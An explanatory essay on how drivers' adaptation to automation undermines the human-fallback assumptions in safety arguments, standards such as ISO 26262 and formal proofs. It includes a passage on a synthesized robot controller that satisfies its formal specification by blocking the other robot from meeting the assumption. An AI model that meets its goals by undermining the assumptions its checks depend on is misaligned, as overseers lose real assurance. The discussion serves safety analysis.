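# Operator Adaptation and Takeover Reliability in Verified Automation

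## What does a safety argument assume about the person who must step in?

A safety argument is a structured case, with or without a formal proof, that a system is acceptably safe under stated assumptions. Engineers write such arguments for cars, aircraft, medical devices and other systems. When automation does most but not all of the work, one of the assumptions usually concerns the human fallback, the driver, pilot or operator who will act when the automation fails or reaches its limits. But working with automation can change people. They may watch it less as they come to trust it, and they get less practice at the task it has taken over. Researchers on flight automation were already describing this problem in the 1980s, and driving automation has since brought it to ordinary motorists.

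Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h on a motorway with four lanes in each direction, and it approaches roadworks that block the leftmost lane. A buzzer sounds and a message reads "Please take over". The driver now has to slow down and move to the right. This scenario comes from *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), a study that varied what the driver was doing beforehand, how early the warning came and what form it took. In the study, pressing the brake pedal immediately switches off the automation and gives the driver control of both steering and speed.

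*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment with a similar handover. The car issues a takeover request, a signal that the human must resume control, when it is seven seconds away from a collision ahead. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 194 metres in that time. Participants hear three beeps and see a message on the windshield. They stop the memory exercise they have been doing, take control, pull out to the left, pass the collision and return to the right-hand lane. They hand control back to the car once they think it is safe.

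### What the driver has to get right

For a handover to succeed, the driver first has to notice that something needs doing. A loud buzzer probably makes this easy much of the time, but some problems set off no buzzer because the automation fails to detect them.

The driver then has to work out which lane is closed, how far off the closure is, and whether another car is in the lane to the right. Someone who has been driving all along already knows most of this, but someone who has been reading has to start from nothing while the car keeps moving. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes the takeover as a cognitive and physical process that takes time, and links slow or poor responses to the driver's reduced engagement beforehand. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

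Whether a human acts in time depends on the takeover time and the time budget. Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if no request comes, to the human's first intervention. The time budget runs from the same starting point to the collision or the system's limit. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, explains that the end point of takeover time is open to dispute. The international standard ISO 21959 puts it at the start of manual driving, which could mean the first visible move back to the controls or the first deliberate steering or braking. The review adopts the second reading. The choice matters because a driver can have both hands on the wheel after two seconds and still not know where to steer. The time budget also has to cover the maneuver itself. If a driver travelling at 100 km/h uses three seconds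 of a seven-second budget to take over, four seconds and about 111 metres remain for everything else.

Finally, the driver has to act competently. Braking too gently leaves the car moving too fast at the roadworks, and a hasty lane change may put it in the path of another vehicle. If pressing the brake also turns off automated steering, a driver who brakes on reflex must also steer, perhaps before looking up.

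The takeover fails if any of these requirements is not met. If each were met 99 times in 100, given that the earlier ones had been, the takeover would succeed about 96 times in 100.

The fifth requirement, which safety arguments usually leave unstated, is that all of this stays true as the person gains experience of the system. The simulator participants got their takeover request between 30 and 60 seconds after the automated driving began, and the experimenters had told them what to do when it came. That is a reasonable way to study how much warning people need, but the resulting figures describe people who had been out of the driving task for a minute at most. A car owner in the sixth month of use may have sat through hundreds of uneventful trips. Anyone who applies the experiment's figures to that owner assumes that those trips changed nothing that matters.

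*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how such a premise can fail. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, one might infer that it will probably fail less than once in a million miles under the same operating conditions. But the inference may no longer hold if other motorists get used to such vehicles and start to drive more aggressively around them, even though nothing in the vehicle has changed. In this example the other motorists adapt, but the same reasoning applies to a human fallback. Experience could also help, since a driver may learn where the system tends to fail and watch more closely there. The premise is therefore an empirical claim that could be wrong in either direction, and a safety argument needs evidence for it just as it needs evidence about the brakes.

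### Who watches, and who is the fallback

How much a safety argument relies on the person depends on how work is divided between person and machine. The car industry describes that division with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels in *J3016* (2021). The human's job changes most across levels 2 to 4.

| | Level 2, partial automation | Level 3, conditional automation | Level 4, high automation |
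|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Watching the road and responding to events | Driver | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver | Person in the driver's seat, when the need arises | System |
| The person's role meanwhile | Supervises throughout | May look away but must stay ready | Passenger |

All three operate only in the conditions their makers designed them for, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. SAE International calls these conditions the operational design domain.

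A Level 2 driver supervises a system that cannot recognize some events on the road and may give no warning of the ones it misses, so the driver has to catch them unprompted. At Level 3, the system watches the road and the user waits for a request to take over. SAE International explains the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having been monitoring it, and calls this readiness receptivity. The Level 3 user also has to respond to obvious mechanical trouble, whether or not the car gives an alert. If a front tire bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, SAE International expects the user to feel it and steer onto the shoulder, but it doesn't expect the user to respond if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

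Supervisors and fallback operators tend to fail at different moments. A supervisor can stop watching weeks before anything happens, and no event will reveal the lapse as long as the automation works. A fallback operator may look away until the system calls for a takeover, so the hard part begins after the alert, when the operator must work out what is happening and act before the time budget runs out.

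At Level 3, the system has to ask the user to take over early enough for them to respond appropriately, and it keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. SAE International does not specify how early the request must come, so the manufacturer has to know how long its users need, which may well depend on how long they have owned the car. Some Level 3 systems can stop by themselves in certain conditions, such as when there is a clear shoulder beside the road, but Level 3 does not guarantee this everywhere. Level 4 guarantees that the car will bring itself to a stable stop if nobody takes over, even if the person in the driver's seat is asleep, so the safety argument no longer needs a human fallback.

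A car's automation level describes what its designers expect of the person inside, not how much the car can do. Someone watching a Level 2 and a Level 3 car pass on a motorway might see no difference between them. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia) describes a Mercedes system that can drive through a city from starting point to destination. Mercedes classes it as Level 2, so the driver has to pay attention, keep both hands on the wheel and take over when necessary. PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that people who use such features are driving, even with their feet off the pedals. Level 3 drivers can pay less attention, but manufacturers are still bringing these systems to market. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen's Chinese arm has begun testing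 a Level 3 system in Hefei and plans deliveries for 2027.

The September 2026 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, like the 2021 edition, uses "role" to mean what a person is expected to do, not necessarily what they actually do. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control and neglects the road still has the role of driver. That makes sense in a vocabulary, and SAE International states that the document is not a safety standard, but it is a mistake to treat the vocabulary as evidence of how drivers behave. The statement "At Level 2 the driver monitors the road" assigns a duty, and researchers have to observe drivers to find out whether they carry it out, in the first week or the fiftieth.

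A safety argument can inherit assumptions about the person who must step in from SAE International's definition of the Level 3 user. SAE requires someone who is qualified and able to drive and who is receptive to requests and evident failures. It also expects a timely and appropriate response. These conditions cover noticing, timing and competence fairly directly. They cover understanding indirectly, because the user has to decide whether to drive on or stop, and nobody can decide that sensibly without knowing what has gone wrong. The definition does not cover how the user changes with use, although elsewhere in the document SAE mentions monitoring the user to counter over-reliance from complacency, chiefly at Levels 2 and 3.

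### What a proof adds

In formal verification, engineers prove that a design meets a requirement, whereas testing can only check a sample of cases. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to advanced AI systems, and they separate it into three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings behave. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that assumes the world behaves as the model describes, and on that assumption proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does not.

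The motorway handover fits this scheme, with invented but plausible numbers. The world model contains a car that holds 100 km/h until its driver brakes, roadworks 194 metres ahead at the moment of the takeover request, and a driver who starts braking within four seconds at a rate of at least 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. For simplicity, the driver stays in the lane and stops. The specification is that the car does not hit the roadworks. Verifying this takes only arithmetic. In the worst case, the car covers 111 metres before the driver brakes and 64 metres while stopping, 175 in all, so it stops 19 metres short of the roadworks.

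If the driver takes five seconds to brake, the car needs 203 metres to stop and reaches the roadworks at about 37 km/h. The proof is still correct, because it applies only to drivers who brake within four seconds.

World models for real systems are far larger, but many will need an assumption like the one about the four seconds. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to include human behavior. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and suggest covering a set of possible behaviors instead of predicting a single one. They also warn that a world model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, so they want the relevant parts of the model to be open to audit or monitoring while the system runs.

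They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage over a safety argument that leaves "the driver will take over" in a user manual. Once someone has written "brakes within four seconds" into a model, others can measure whether drivers do. But they have to keep measuring, because writing an assumption down does not keep it true.

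For automated driving, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check during operation whether the world model's assumptions about the operational design domain still hold, and trigger a backup action if they do not. The conditions that SAE International lists for that domain concern factors such as the road, traffic, weather and time of day. A monitor based on that list could report that every condition is met even though the driver, after months of trouble-free trips, has stopped watching the road.

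When an operator no longer behaves as a correct proof assumed, the proof alone cannot establish whether the system is safe. It doesn't show that the car is safe with a five-second driver, or that it is dangerous, since that driver might steer around the roadworks instead of stopping. Drawing a stronger conclusion requires knowing how far, and how quickly, real operators depart from the model's assumptions.

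## How do safety standards put a number on human fallback?

Carmakers have to estimate how people will respond to a failure before anyone has bought the car. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, gives them a method. Functional safety deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Early in development, engineers list possible malfunctions, consider each one in various driving situations, and rate every combination for severity, exposure and controllability. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the company must develop and test the system.

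Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in the driving situation, regardless of how often the part fails. A situation that comes up a few times a year is E2, and one that comes up on almost every drive is E4.

The standard accounts for the human fallback through controllability, the estimated ability of drivers and others involved to avoid harm when the fault occurs. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) lists the controllability classes from the standard's 2011 edition. The last column below shows the ASIL for each class when severity and exposure are both at their highest.

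| Class | Description | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm | ASIL at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

ASIL D carries the strictest requirements and ASIL A the lightest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for the full table, which is to add the three class numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower or any class number is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough.

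### One hazard, two drivers

Suppose a Level 2 car is steering itself along a motorway when its lane-centering computer loses power and, without warning, the steering stops following the lane. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), an analysis for the US road safety regulator, rates this kind of failure ASIL B if the driver is engaged and ASIL D if not.

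Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives ASIL D, so at least one driving situation must have received all three. The driver's attention presumably doesn't change how badly a crash injures people or how often they use motorways. So if the same situation rates no higher than B with an engaged driver, its controllability must be C1 or better. The lower rating therefore depends on at least 99% of engaged drivers taking control in time. At 95%, the controllability class would be C2 and the hazard would need ASIL C.

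The difference affects a manufacturer's costs. ISO 26262 recommends deliberate fault injection in software testing up to ASIL C and highly recommends it at ASIL D. At ASIL C and D, it also highly recommends comparing the finished code with the design model, a step that Khastgir and colleagues say adds considerable cost. If the driver may not respond, the car might also need to keep steering after a fault, perhaps by using three controllers so that two can outvote a faulty third.

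Khastgir and colleagues say that the industry is always driven toward lower ASILs to save money, and that this bias can make ratings inconsistent. Ellims and Monkhouse (2012), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, add that severity and exposure are largely fixed for a given situation, so developers can mainly influence controllability. They can honestly get a lower ASIL by designing a failure that is easier to handle, but they can get the same ASIL by being optimistic about drivers.

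### How engineers justify the rating

Most of the justification for a controllability rating comes from expert judgment. ISO 26262 includes example tables of driving situations and the actions that would avoid harm. Ellims and Monkhouse count 14 such actions, 12 of which amount to keeping the car on its path or braking. They found it much less clear how to build evidence for a rating. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a method and worked results for systems that control a car's motion, though Khastgir and colleagues found no guidance on rating controllability in the 2015 edition.

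European manufacturers also wrote a voluntary Code of Practice for driver assistance systems, which came from three projects called RESPONSE between 1998 and 2008. According to RESPONSE, manufacturers previously had no clear targets for how drivers should interact with such systems. The code aims at systems that drivers can fully control. EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) extends the work to automated driving. It came from L3Pilot, a project in which more than 750 people tested 70 vehicles in seven countries.

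Tests with drivers can supply firmer evidence. Ellims and Monkhouse studied electric motors mounted inside the wheels, where a fault on one side makes the car turn. They injected such faults in 89 trial runs. In the trace they publish, the driver began to correct the steering after about 0.2 seconds and had finished by 0.5 seconds. This resembled the reflex that earlier studies found when wind gusts or steering faults pushed a car sideways. Ellims and Monkhouse limited the permitted disturbance so that the car would stay in its lane.

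That is a good case for a favorable controllability rating, because the driver needs only a reflex learned in ordinary driving. But the reflex depends on the driver holding the wheel and steering, so the result doesn't apply to a driver who has let go. Ellims and Monkhouse also warn that a response requiring thought can take a second or more, which is too long for many failures in a car's drive system.

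### How many drivers a test needs

If a fraction *p* of all drivers could control a particular failure, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all control it is *pⁿ*. With *p* at 0.90, the bottom of class C2, 20 drivers would all succeed about 12% of the time. So even if all 20 drivers in a test succeed, 10% of all drivers may still be unable to control the failure.

To claim at least *p* with 95% confidence, the company needs a sample so large that a true share of *p* or less would produce a perfect score no more than 5% of the time:

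*pⁿ* ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*)

For 90% of drivers this gives 28.4, so the test needs 29 drivers and no failures. For 99% it gives 298.1, so the test needs 299. By the same formula, 20 successes out of 20 support a claim of only about 86%, which falls short of C2. A single failure raises the requirement for C2 from 29 drivers to 46.

The engaged driver in the lane-centering example needed C1. Establishing that by testing alone would require putting 299 drivers through the failure and having every one of them handle it. This may be why these ratings depend so much on judgment.

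The formula also assumes that the drivers are independent and represent the people who will use the car. Eighty-nine runs therefore need 89 different drivers, because someone who has already experienced the failure may expect it the next time. Even if 299 newcomers all pass the test, that is weak evidence of how they would respond after six months of ownership.

### Whether experts agree

Khastgir and colleagues gathered 12 practitioners for a workshop, eight of them functional safety specialists who had taken part in international discussions on ISO 26262. In groups of four, they rated two hazardous events involving a slow driverless pod. In one event, the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked when it shouldn't have.

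In the first round, the three groups assigned three different ASILs to each event, ranging from A to C for the collision. After the organizers reshuffled the groups, two rated the collision ASIL C and the third decided it needed no ASIL, a gap of three levels. The organizers then gave the groups explicit rules for rating severity and controllability. By the last round, the groups agreed on ASIL A for the braking event, but the spread in their controllability ratings had grown for both events. Participants said they had read the rules differently and made different assumptions about the pod.

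The study was small, with only twelve experts, and they had less information than they would have had on a real project. It also concerned a pod without a steering wheel, which is a different problem from a driver's takeover. Still, the experts disagreed by more than the difference between an attentive and an inattentive driver in the lane-centering example.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring figure of about 90% agreement between two safety engineers, who independently reviewed 3,000 cases collected from real automotive projects, all concerning unintended drive force. However, the engineers had trained together on the definitions and were checking analyses other engineers had completed, which is easier than rating a hazard from scratch. Wu and colleagues also tested nine language models on the cases. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 0.514 out of 1 for severity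 but only 0.216 for controllability, on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

### When the driver looks away

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but an automated car can also cause harm with every part working as designed, for instance when its camera misreads a lane marking. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, published in 2022 as ISO 21448, covers these hazards. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, with clauses on how to analyze it and design against it.

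ISO's final draft calls foreseeable misuse "indirect misuse" when it leaves the driver unable to control the system's hazardous behavior. A Level 2 driver who stops watching the road seems to fit that description. The standard does not cover deliberate abuse, and the draft's example is a driver who fools the steering-wheel sensor with a substitute hand. The boundary may be hard to draw in practice, because a driver who has learned that an occasional light touch prevents the warnings is using their own hand and may sincerely believe they are supervising.

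Brewer and colleagues treated driver inattention at Level 2 as foreseeable misuse and assumed C3 for inattentive drivers. They suggested that designers presume inattention unless a reliable check verifies that the driver is engaged. They also noted that an assumption of attention can carry over when a component is reused. Engineers normally analyze power steering and brakes on the assumption that an engaged driver will deal with a fault. That assumption may no longer hold when an automated system controls the same steering motor.

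Level 3 permits the driver to look away, so doing so is not misuse. Brewer and colleagues assume C3 here too, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* likewise says that controllability will generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upward. This cautious choice gives no credit for human rescue, so severity and exposure determine the ASIL.

But a Level 3 car still depends on the person as its fallback when it issues a takeover request. Brewer and colleagues list an improper transition of control, which includes giving the driver too little time, as a separate hazard and rate it ASIL D at Level 3. That rating requires the manufacturer to develop the handover system with great rigor, but it doesn't specify how many seconds the driver needs, so even a flawlessly engineered request can come too late. Ellims and Monkhouse make the general point that a system is unsafe,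 however rigorous the design work, if its safety requirements don't match how drivers react.

Controllability probably has to include a time budget to remain meaningful at Level 3. "Ninety percent of users can take over" is too vague to test, but an experiment could refute the claim that "ninety percent can take over within seven seconds after reading for half an hour." *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that engineers record the evidence behind each controllability class, so that a reviewer can trace the class to tests in which experimenters injected faults or observed people's responses. It also accepts telematics, the data that vehicles send back from the road, as evidence.

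### The operator in the control room

Chemical plants and refineries also rely on human fallback, such as an operator closing a valve when an alarm sounds because a tank is filling too fast. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers list the independent barriers between a fault and an accident and assign each a probability of failing when needed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives a typical failure probability of 0.1 for operator action, and 0.01 at best. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* likewise equates one credit with a failure probability of 0.1.

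If the tank would otherwise overflow once in 10 years, an operator assumed to fail one time in ten reduces the estimate to once in 100 years. If the operator actually fails three times in ten, the tank overflows about once in 33 years.

A failure probability of 0.1 looks similar to the 90% threshold for C2, but the process industry attaches more conditions to it. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* requires the alarm and response to be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. Nuisance alarms or a flood of alarms can undermine the credit given to the response. The operator must also have enough time to notice, decide and act. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) adds that the person must be physically capable of the action, and that other tasks are almost always under way when the alarm sounds.

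Claiming more risk reduction from the operator brings stricter obligations. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts alarms that reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 in a low-integrity class. Anything above that counts as a safety instrumented system and has to meet a more demanding standard. Both classes need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than general alarms. An employer can arrange all this for a control room, but a carmaker has far less influence over a customer who bought the car two years ago.

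Even so, the figure may be optimistic. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the response has a 90% chance of success.

### Ranking hazards with coarse numbers

A defender of controllability ratings could answer criticism of their accuracy by saying that engineers only need to know which hazards deserve the most work. The classes are broad because nobody can predict driver behavior to within a percentage point. The method is also cautious in places. Each hazard takes its worst rating across all the driving situations considered. Ellims and Monkhouse observe that ISO 26262 has no concept of partial control, so it gives no credit for braking that makes a crash less severe but comes too late to avoid it.

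This defense works well against random error and against optimism that affects every rating equally, because the hazards would stay in the same order. But inattention affects some ratings more than others. Brewer and colleagues rate a system that actively steers the car out of its lane ASIL D whether or not the driver is engaged, while a sudden loss of lane centering rises from ASIL B with an engaged driver to ASIL D with a disengaged one. A manufacturer that wrongly assumed drivers were attentive would rate the loss of lane centering two levels too low and rank it below a hazard that should have the same rating.

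Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues criticize the ISO 26262 hazard analysis as static. Engineers make it during the concept phase, when the only drivers they can observe are test participants and drivers of earlier models. They can still consider what might happen later, and guidelines from the British motor industry's software reliability association already listed attentiveness and driver experience among the factors in controllability in 1994. But engineers can't tell from such a list how those factors will change over years of use. ISO 21448 leaves more room for correction because its scope includes activities during the operation phase. A manufacturer could use that phase to check whether owners still respond as the original rating assumed, if it collects data on drivers as well as cars.

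## What goes wrong in the argument when the operator changes?

A company that relies on the earlier proof, that a car stops short of the roadworks if its driver starts braking within four seconds, could still see crashes for three reasons. The engineer may have made an arithmetic error, so that the conclusion doesn't follow even for a four-second driver. The arithmetic may be right but the four-second estimate wrong, because drivers needed five seconds all along. Or drivers may have needed four seconds when the company tested them, but five after half a year with a car that rarely needed them to take over.

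A proof checker can catch an arithmetic error, and better measurements before launch can catch a wrong estimate. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives an aviation example of a wrong estimate. Boeing estimated that the 787 would have one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. A change in the operator after launch is harder to catch, because tests of people new to the system can't detect it.

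The Flight Safety Foundation (2018) likewise separates assumptions that were incorrect originally from those that became incorrect over time. An assumption can become incorrect for reasons unrelated to the system, such as a change in the weather, but the ones that matter here become incorrect because the system was deployed. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example when they remark that motorists grow more aggressive around automated cars. Their remark is about road testing, but it applies equally to a proof.

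### The failure rate and the chance of rescue

Let λ be the average number of times per hour that the automation fails in a way that needs human intervention, and let *q* be the probability that the human then fails to prevent harm. Harm therefore occurs at an average rate of λ*q* per hour.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss road tests in which a safety driver supervises an experimental car. They say the safety case has to account for both the failures expected during the test and how well supervisors cope with failures of that kind and frequency. They suggest a similar approach could work for production cars with advanced partial automation.

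Suppose a software update divides λ by *a* while *q* grows by a factor of *b*. The new harm rate is *b*/*a* times the old one, so harm falls only if *b* is smaller than *a*. A company that treats *q* as fixed assumes that *b* is 1, so it expects harm to fall by a factor of *a*. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

| | Failures needing the driver (λ) | Chance of no rescue (*q*) | Forecast harm, with *q* fixed at 0.02 | Actual harm |
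|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 per 100 hours | 0.02 | 1 per 5,000 hours | 1 per 5,000 hours |
| After a hundredfold improvement | 1 per 10,000 hours | 0.5 | 1 per 500,000 hours | 1 per 20,000 hours |
| After a tenfold improvement | 1 per 1,000 hours | 0.3 | 1 per 50,000 hours | 1 per 3,333 hours |

The hundredfold improvement cuts harm to a quarter of its earlier level, which is still 25 times the forecast, while the tenfold improvement increases harm by half.

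Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a *q* that starts at 0.02 can grow at most fiftyfold. Any update that cuts failures by more than a factor of 50 therefore must reduce harm, even if the driver falls asleep. Smaller improvements are the danger in this example, because they leave enough failures to hurt people but perhaps too few to keep a driver alert.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) think that *q* would most likely rise, because better driving software makes safety drivers less able to step in when needed. These drivers may be less aware of the surrounding traffic and slower to believe that the car needs help. This is a judgment, not a measurement, and the evidence for it comes from studies of how people behave once they trust a machine.

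Zhao and colleagues also point out that a rescuer's success depends on which failures occur. As a result, *q* can rise even if the driver hasn't changed. Suppose 90% of failures are obvious and drivers fail to rescue 1% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and drivers fail to rescue 11% of them. Overall, *q* is 0.02. If engineers eliminate the obvious failures, λ falls tenfold but *q* rises to 0.11, so harm falls by only 45%.

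Total harm still falls, however, because it is the sum of λ*q* over all types of failure, and removing a type can't make the sum larger. Harm can rise only if drivers get worse at handling the remaining failures or the update introduces new ones. A company that sees *q* rise in its records should therefore check whether the mix of failures has changed before it blames its customers.

### Why the two failure probabilities don't simply multiply

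The formula λ*q* can hold even when human and machine failures are related, provided that *q* is the human's error rate in the moments when the machine has failed. The argument goes wrong when engineers take the human's error rate from other conditions, such as ordinary driving, and multiply it by the machine's.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 60%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, of hazards, compared with 20% for the person alone. The paper limits the argument to weakly correlated errors and mentions complacency as a risk. Dalrymple and colleagues attach the same condition when they multiply the failure rates of redundant components. Independence would mean that the human is no more or less likely to miss a hazard when the machine has missed it.

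One reason to doubt this is that some situations are hard for both the machine and the person. A low sun can wash out lane markings for a camera and a driver. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites two classic results. Knight and Leveson found that human teams working independently still made correlated mistakes, and Eckhardt and Lee attributed such correlation to inputs that are difficult for everyone. The paper also argues that people and machines fail in different ways. Altered images that reliably fool image classifiers influence people only under severe time limits, and even then much less. The overlap may therefore be modest for some tasks, but it needs to be measured.

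The other reason is that a reliable machine can make people inattentive. When this happens, a driver's error rate in a car without automation is weak evidence of how the same driver will perform in a car that almost never fails.

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) built a model of breast screening that can represent both effects. Software marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. Their figures are for patients who have cancer, and are hypothetical but realistic in size.

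| Type of case | Share of cancers in practice | Software misses it | Reader misses it when the software succeeds | Reader misses it when the software fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Across all cases, the software misses 10.4% of cancers and the reader misses 18.9%. If these failures were independent, both would miss the same cancer in 2.0% of cases, but the table gives 4.8%. About half of the difference arises because cases that are difficult for the software are also difficult for the reader. This adds 1.4 points, which would bring the joint figure to 3.4%. The added amount is the covariance, which measures how far the two error rates rise and fall together from case to case. The rest of the difference arises because readers do worse when the software has failed, even on cases of the same type. Readers may be relying on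 the software's marks, although Strigini and colleagues caution that cases within one type may also differ in difficulty.

Strigini and colleagues then ask what better software would achieve. Cutting its misses tenfold on easy cases reduces the reader's misses from 18.9% to only 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cases reduces them to 17.1%. Both results assume that readers react to the software as before. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers might become less attentive as the tool improves, but add that this might not happen in screening, because cancers and software misses are so rare that readers may never notice the improvement.

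The same may be true of drivers. If a car fails once per 10,000 hours, someone who drives it for an hour a day would meet a failure about every 27 years, and probably couldn't tell it from a car that fails a tenth as often. If people adapt to what they experience, most of the rise in *q* should come as failures go from weekly to yearly, and later improvements should raise it less.

### Small errors over many steps

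Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for a world model that may be wrong. Suppose a system provably meets its safety specification for *n* steps if the model is right, and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, because that is the chance that the model is right *n* times in a row.

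If each step lasts one second, 100,000 steps make about 28 hours of driving. Over that period, the bound is 0.905 if ε is one in a million and 0.368 if ε is one in 100,000. In the second case, the proof no longer rules out crashes in 63% of cars, though the actual share could be lower because a driver can depart from the model and still have an uneventful trip.

The bound holds only if ε is valid for the whole period. Suppose engineers measure an ε of one in a million with new owners, but the true value rises to one in 100,000 halfway through the period as the owners get used to the car. The correct bound is then 0.577 instead of 0.905, even though the proof and the original measurement were both correct.

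Raising 1 − ε to a power also multiplies probabilities, so it requires either independent errors or an ε that holds at each step regardless of what happened at earlier steps. Errors about people tend to persist. A driver who isn't watching the road this second probably won't be watching it the next. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) compares two steps that each fail 5% of the time. With independent failures, at least one step fails in 9.75% of runs and both fail in 0.25%. With the correlation found in the study, those figures become 8.33% and 1.67%. Correlation therefore reduces the number of runs with any error, which helps if a single error is enough to cause harm. But it also makes the two steps more likely to fail together, which is a problem for a human fallback, because a backup helps only if it works when the main system fails.

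### When a system undermines its own assumption

Engineers who verify large systems often split them into components and give each a contract. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) describes such a contract as a pair (*A*, *G*), where the component must ensure the guarantee *G* whenever its environment satisfies the assumption *A*. For the car at the roadworks, *A* is that the driver brakes within four seconds and *G* is that the car doesn't hit anything. The proof establishes only that *G* holds if *A* does.

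Something else has to establish the assumption *A*. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses a rule that requires a second component to assure the assumption unconditionally. Software can sometimes meet that requirement, but no driver can.

The proof for each of two components may also assume that the other behaves correctly, which looks circular. According to *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), researchers have used induction over time to make such proofs sound since at least 1981. Both components must start out correctly. The engineer then shows that if both have behaved correctly so far, each will behave correctly at the next step. It follows that neither ever fails. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses this induction to resolve the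 mutual assumptions of its controllers.

For a supervised car, the induction would require that faultless driving up to now ensure an attentive driver in the next moment. But if trust erodes attention, better driving by the car makes the driver less likely to stay as attentive as the contract requires.

The statement "*A* implies *G*" is true whenever *A* is false, so a system can satisfy it by making its own assumption fail. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show this with a robot in a maze of six cells. The robot has to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that a second robot keeps visiting the other two. They used a program to construct a strategy that meets this specification. In that strategy, the first robot waits for the second to move away, drives into one of the second robot's corners and stays there forever. The second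 robot can no longer do what the assumption requires, so the strategy is formally correct even though the first robot never finishes its own task.

A car doesn't distract its driver strategically, but the effect on the proof is similar. A design that puts every driver to sleep would satisfy "if the driver responds in time, the car is safe" just as well as one that keeps them awake.

Majumdar and colleagues fix the problem by requiring that the system always leave its environment able to fulfill the assumption. That rules out parking in the other robot's corner. This requirement is probably too weak for people, because a bored driver is still able to watch the road. A useful requirement for a car would also have to cover how likely drivers are to respond.

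An estimate of *q* may stop being true once a company acts on it. Machine learning researchers call a similar problem performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a shift in the data caused by deploying a predictive model. For example, a forecast of light traffic on a road can attract enough drivers to fill it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount a result that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon found in the 1950s. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published.

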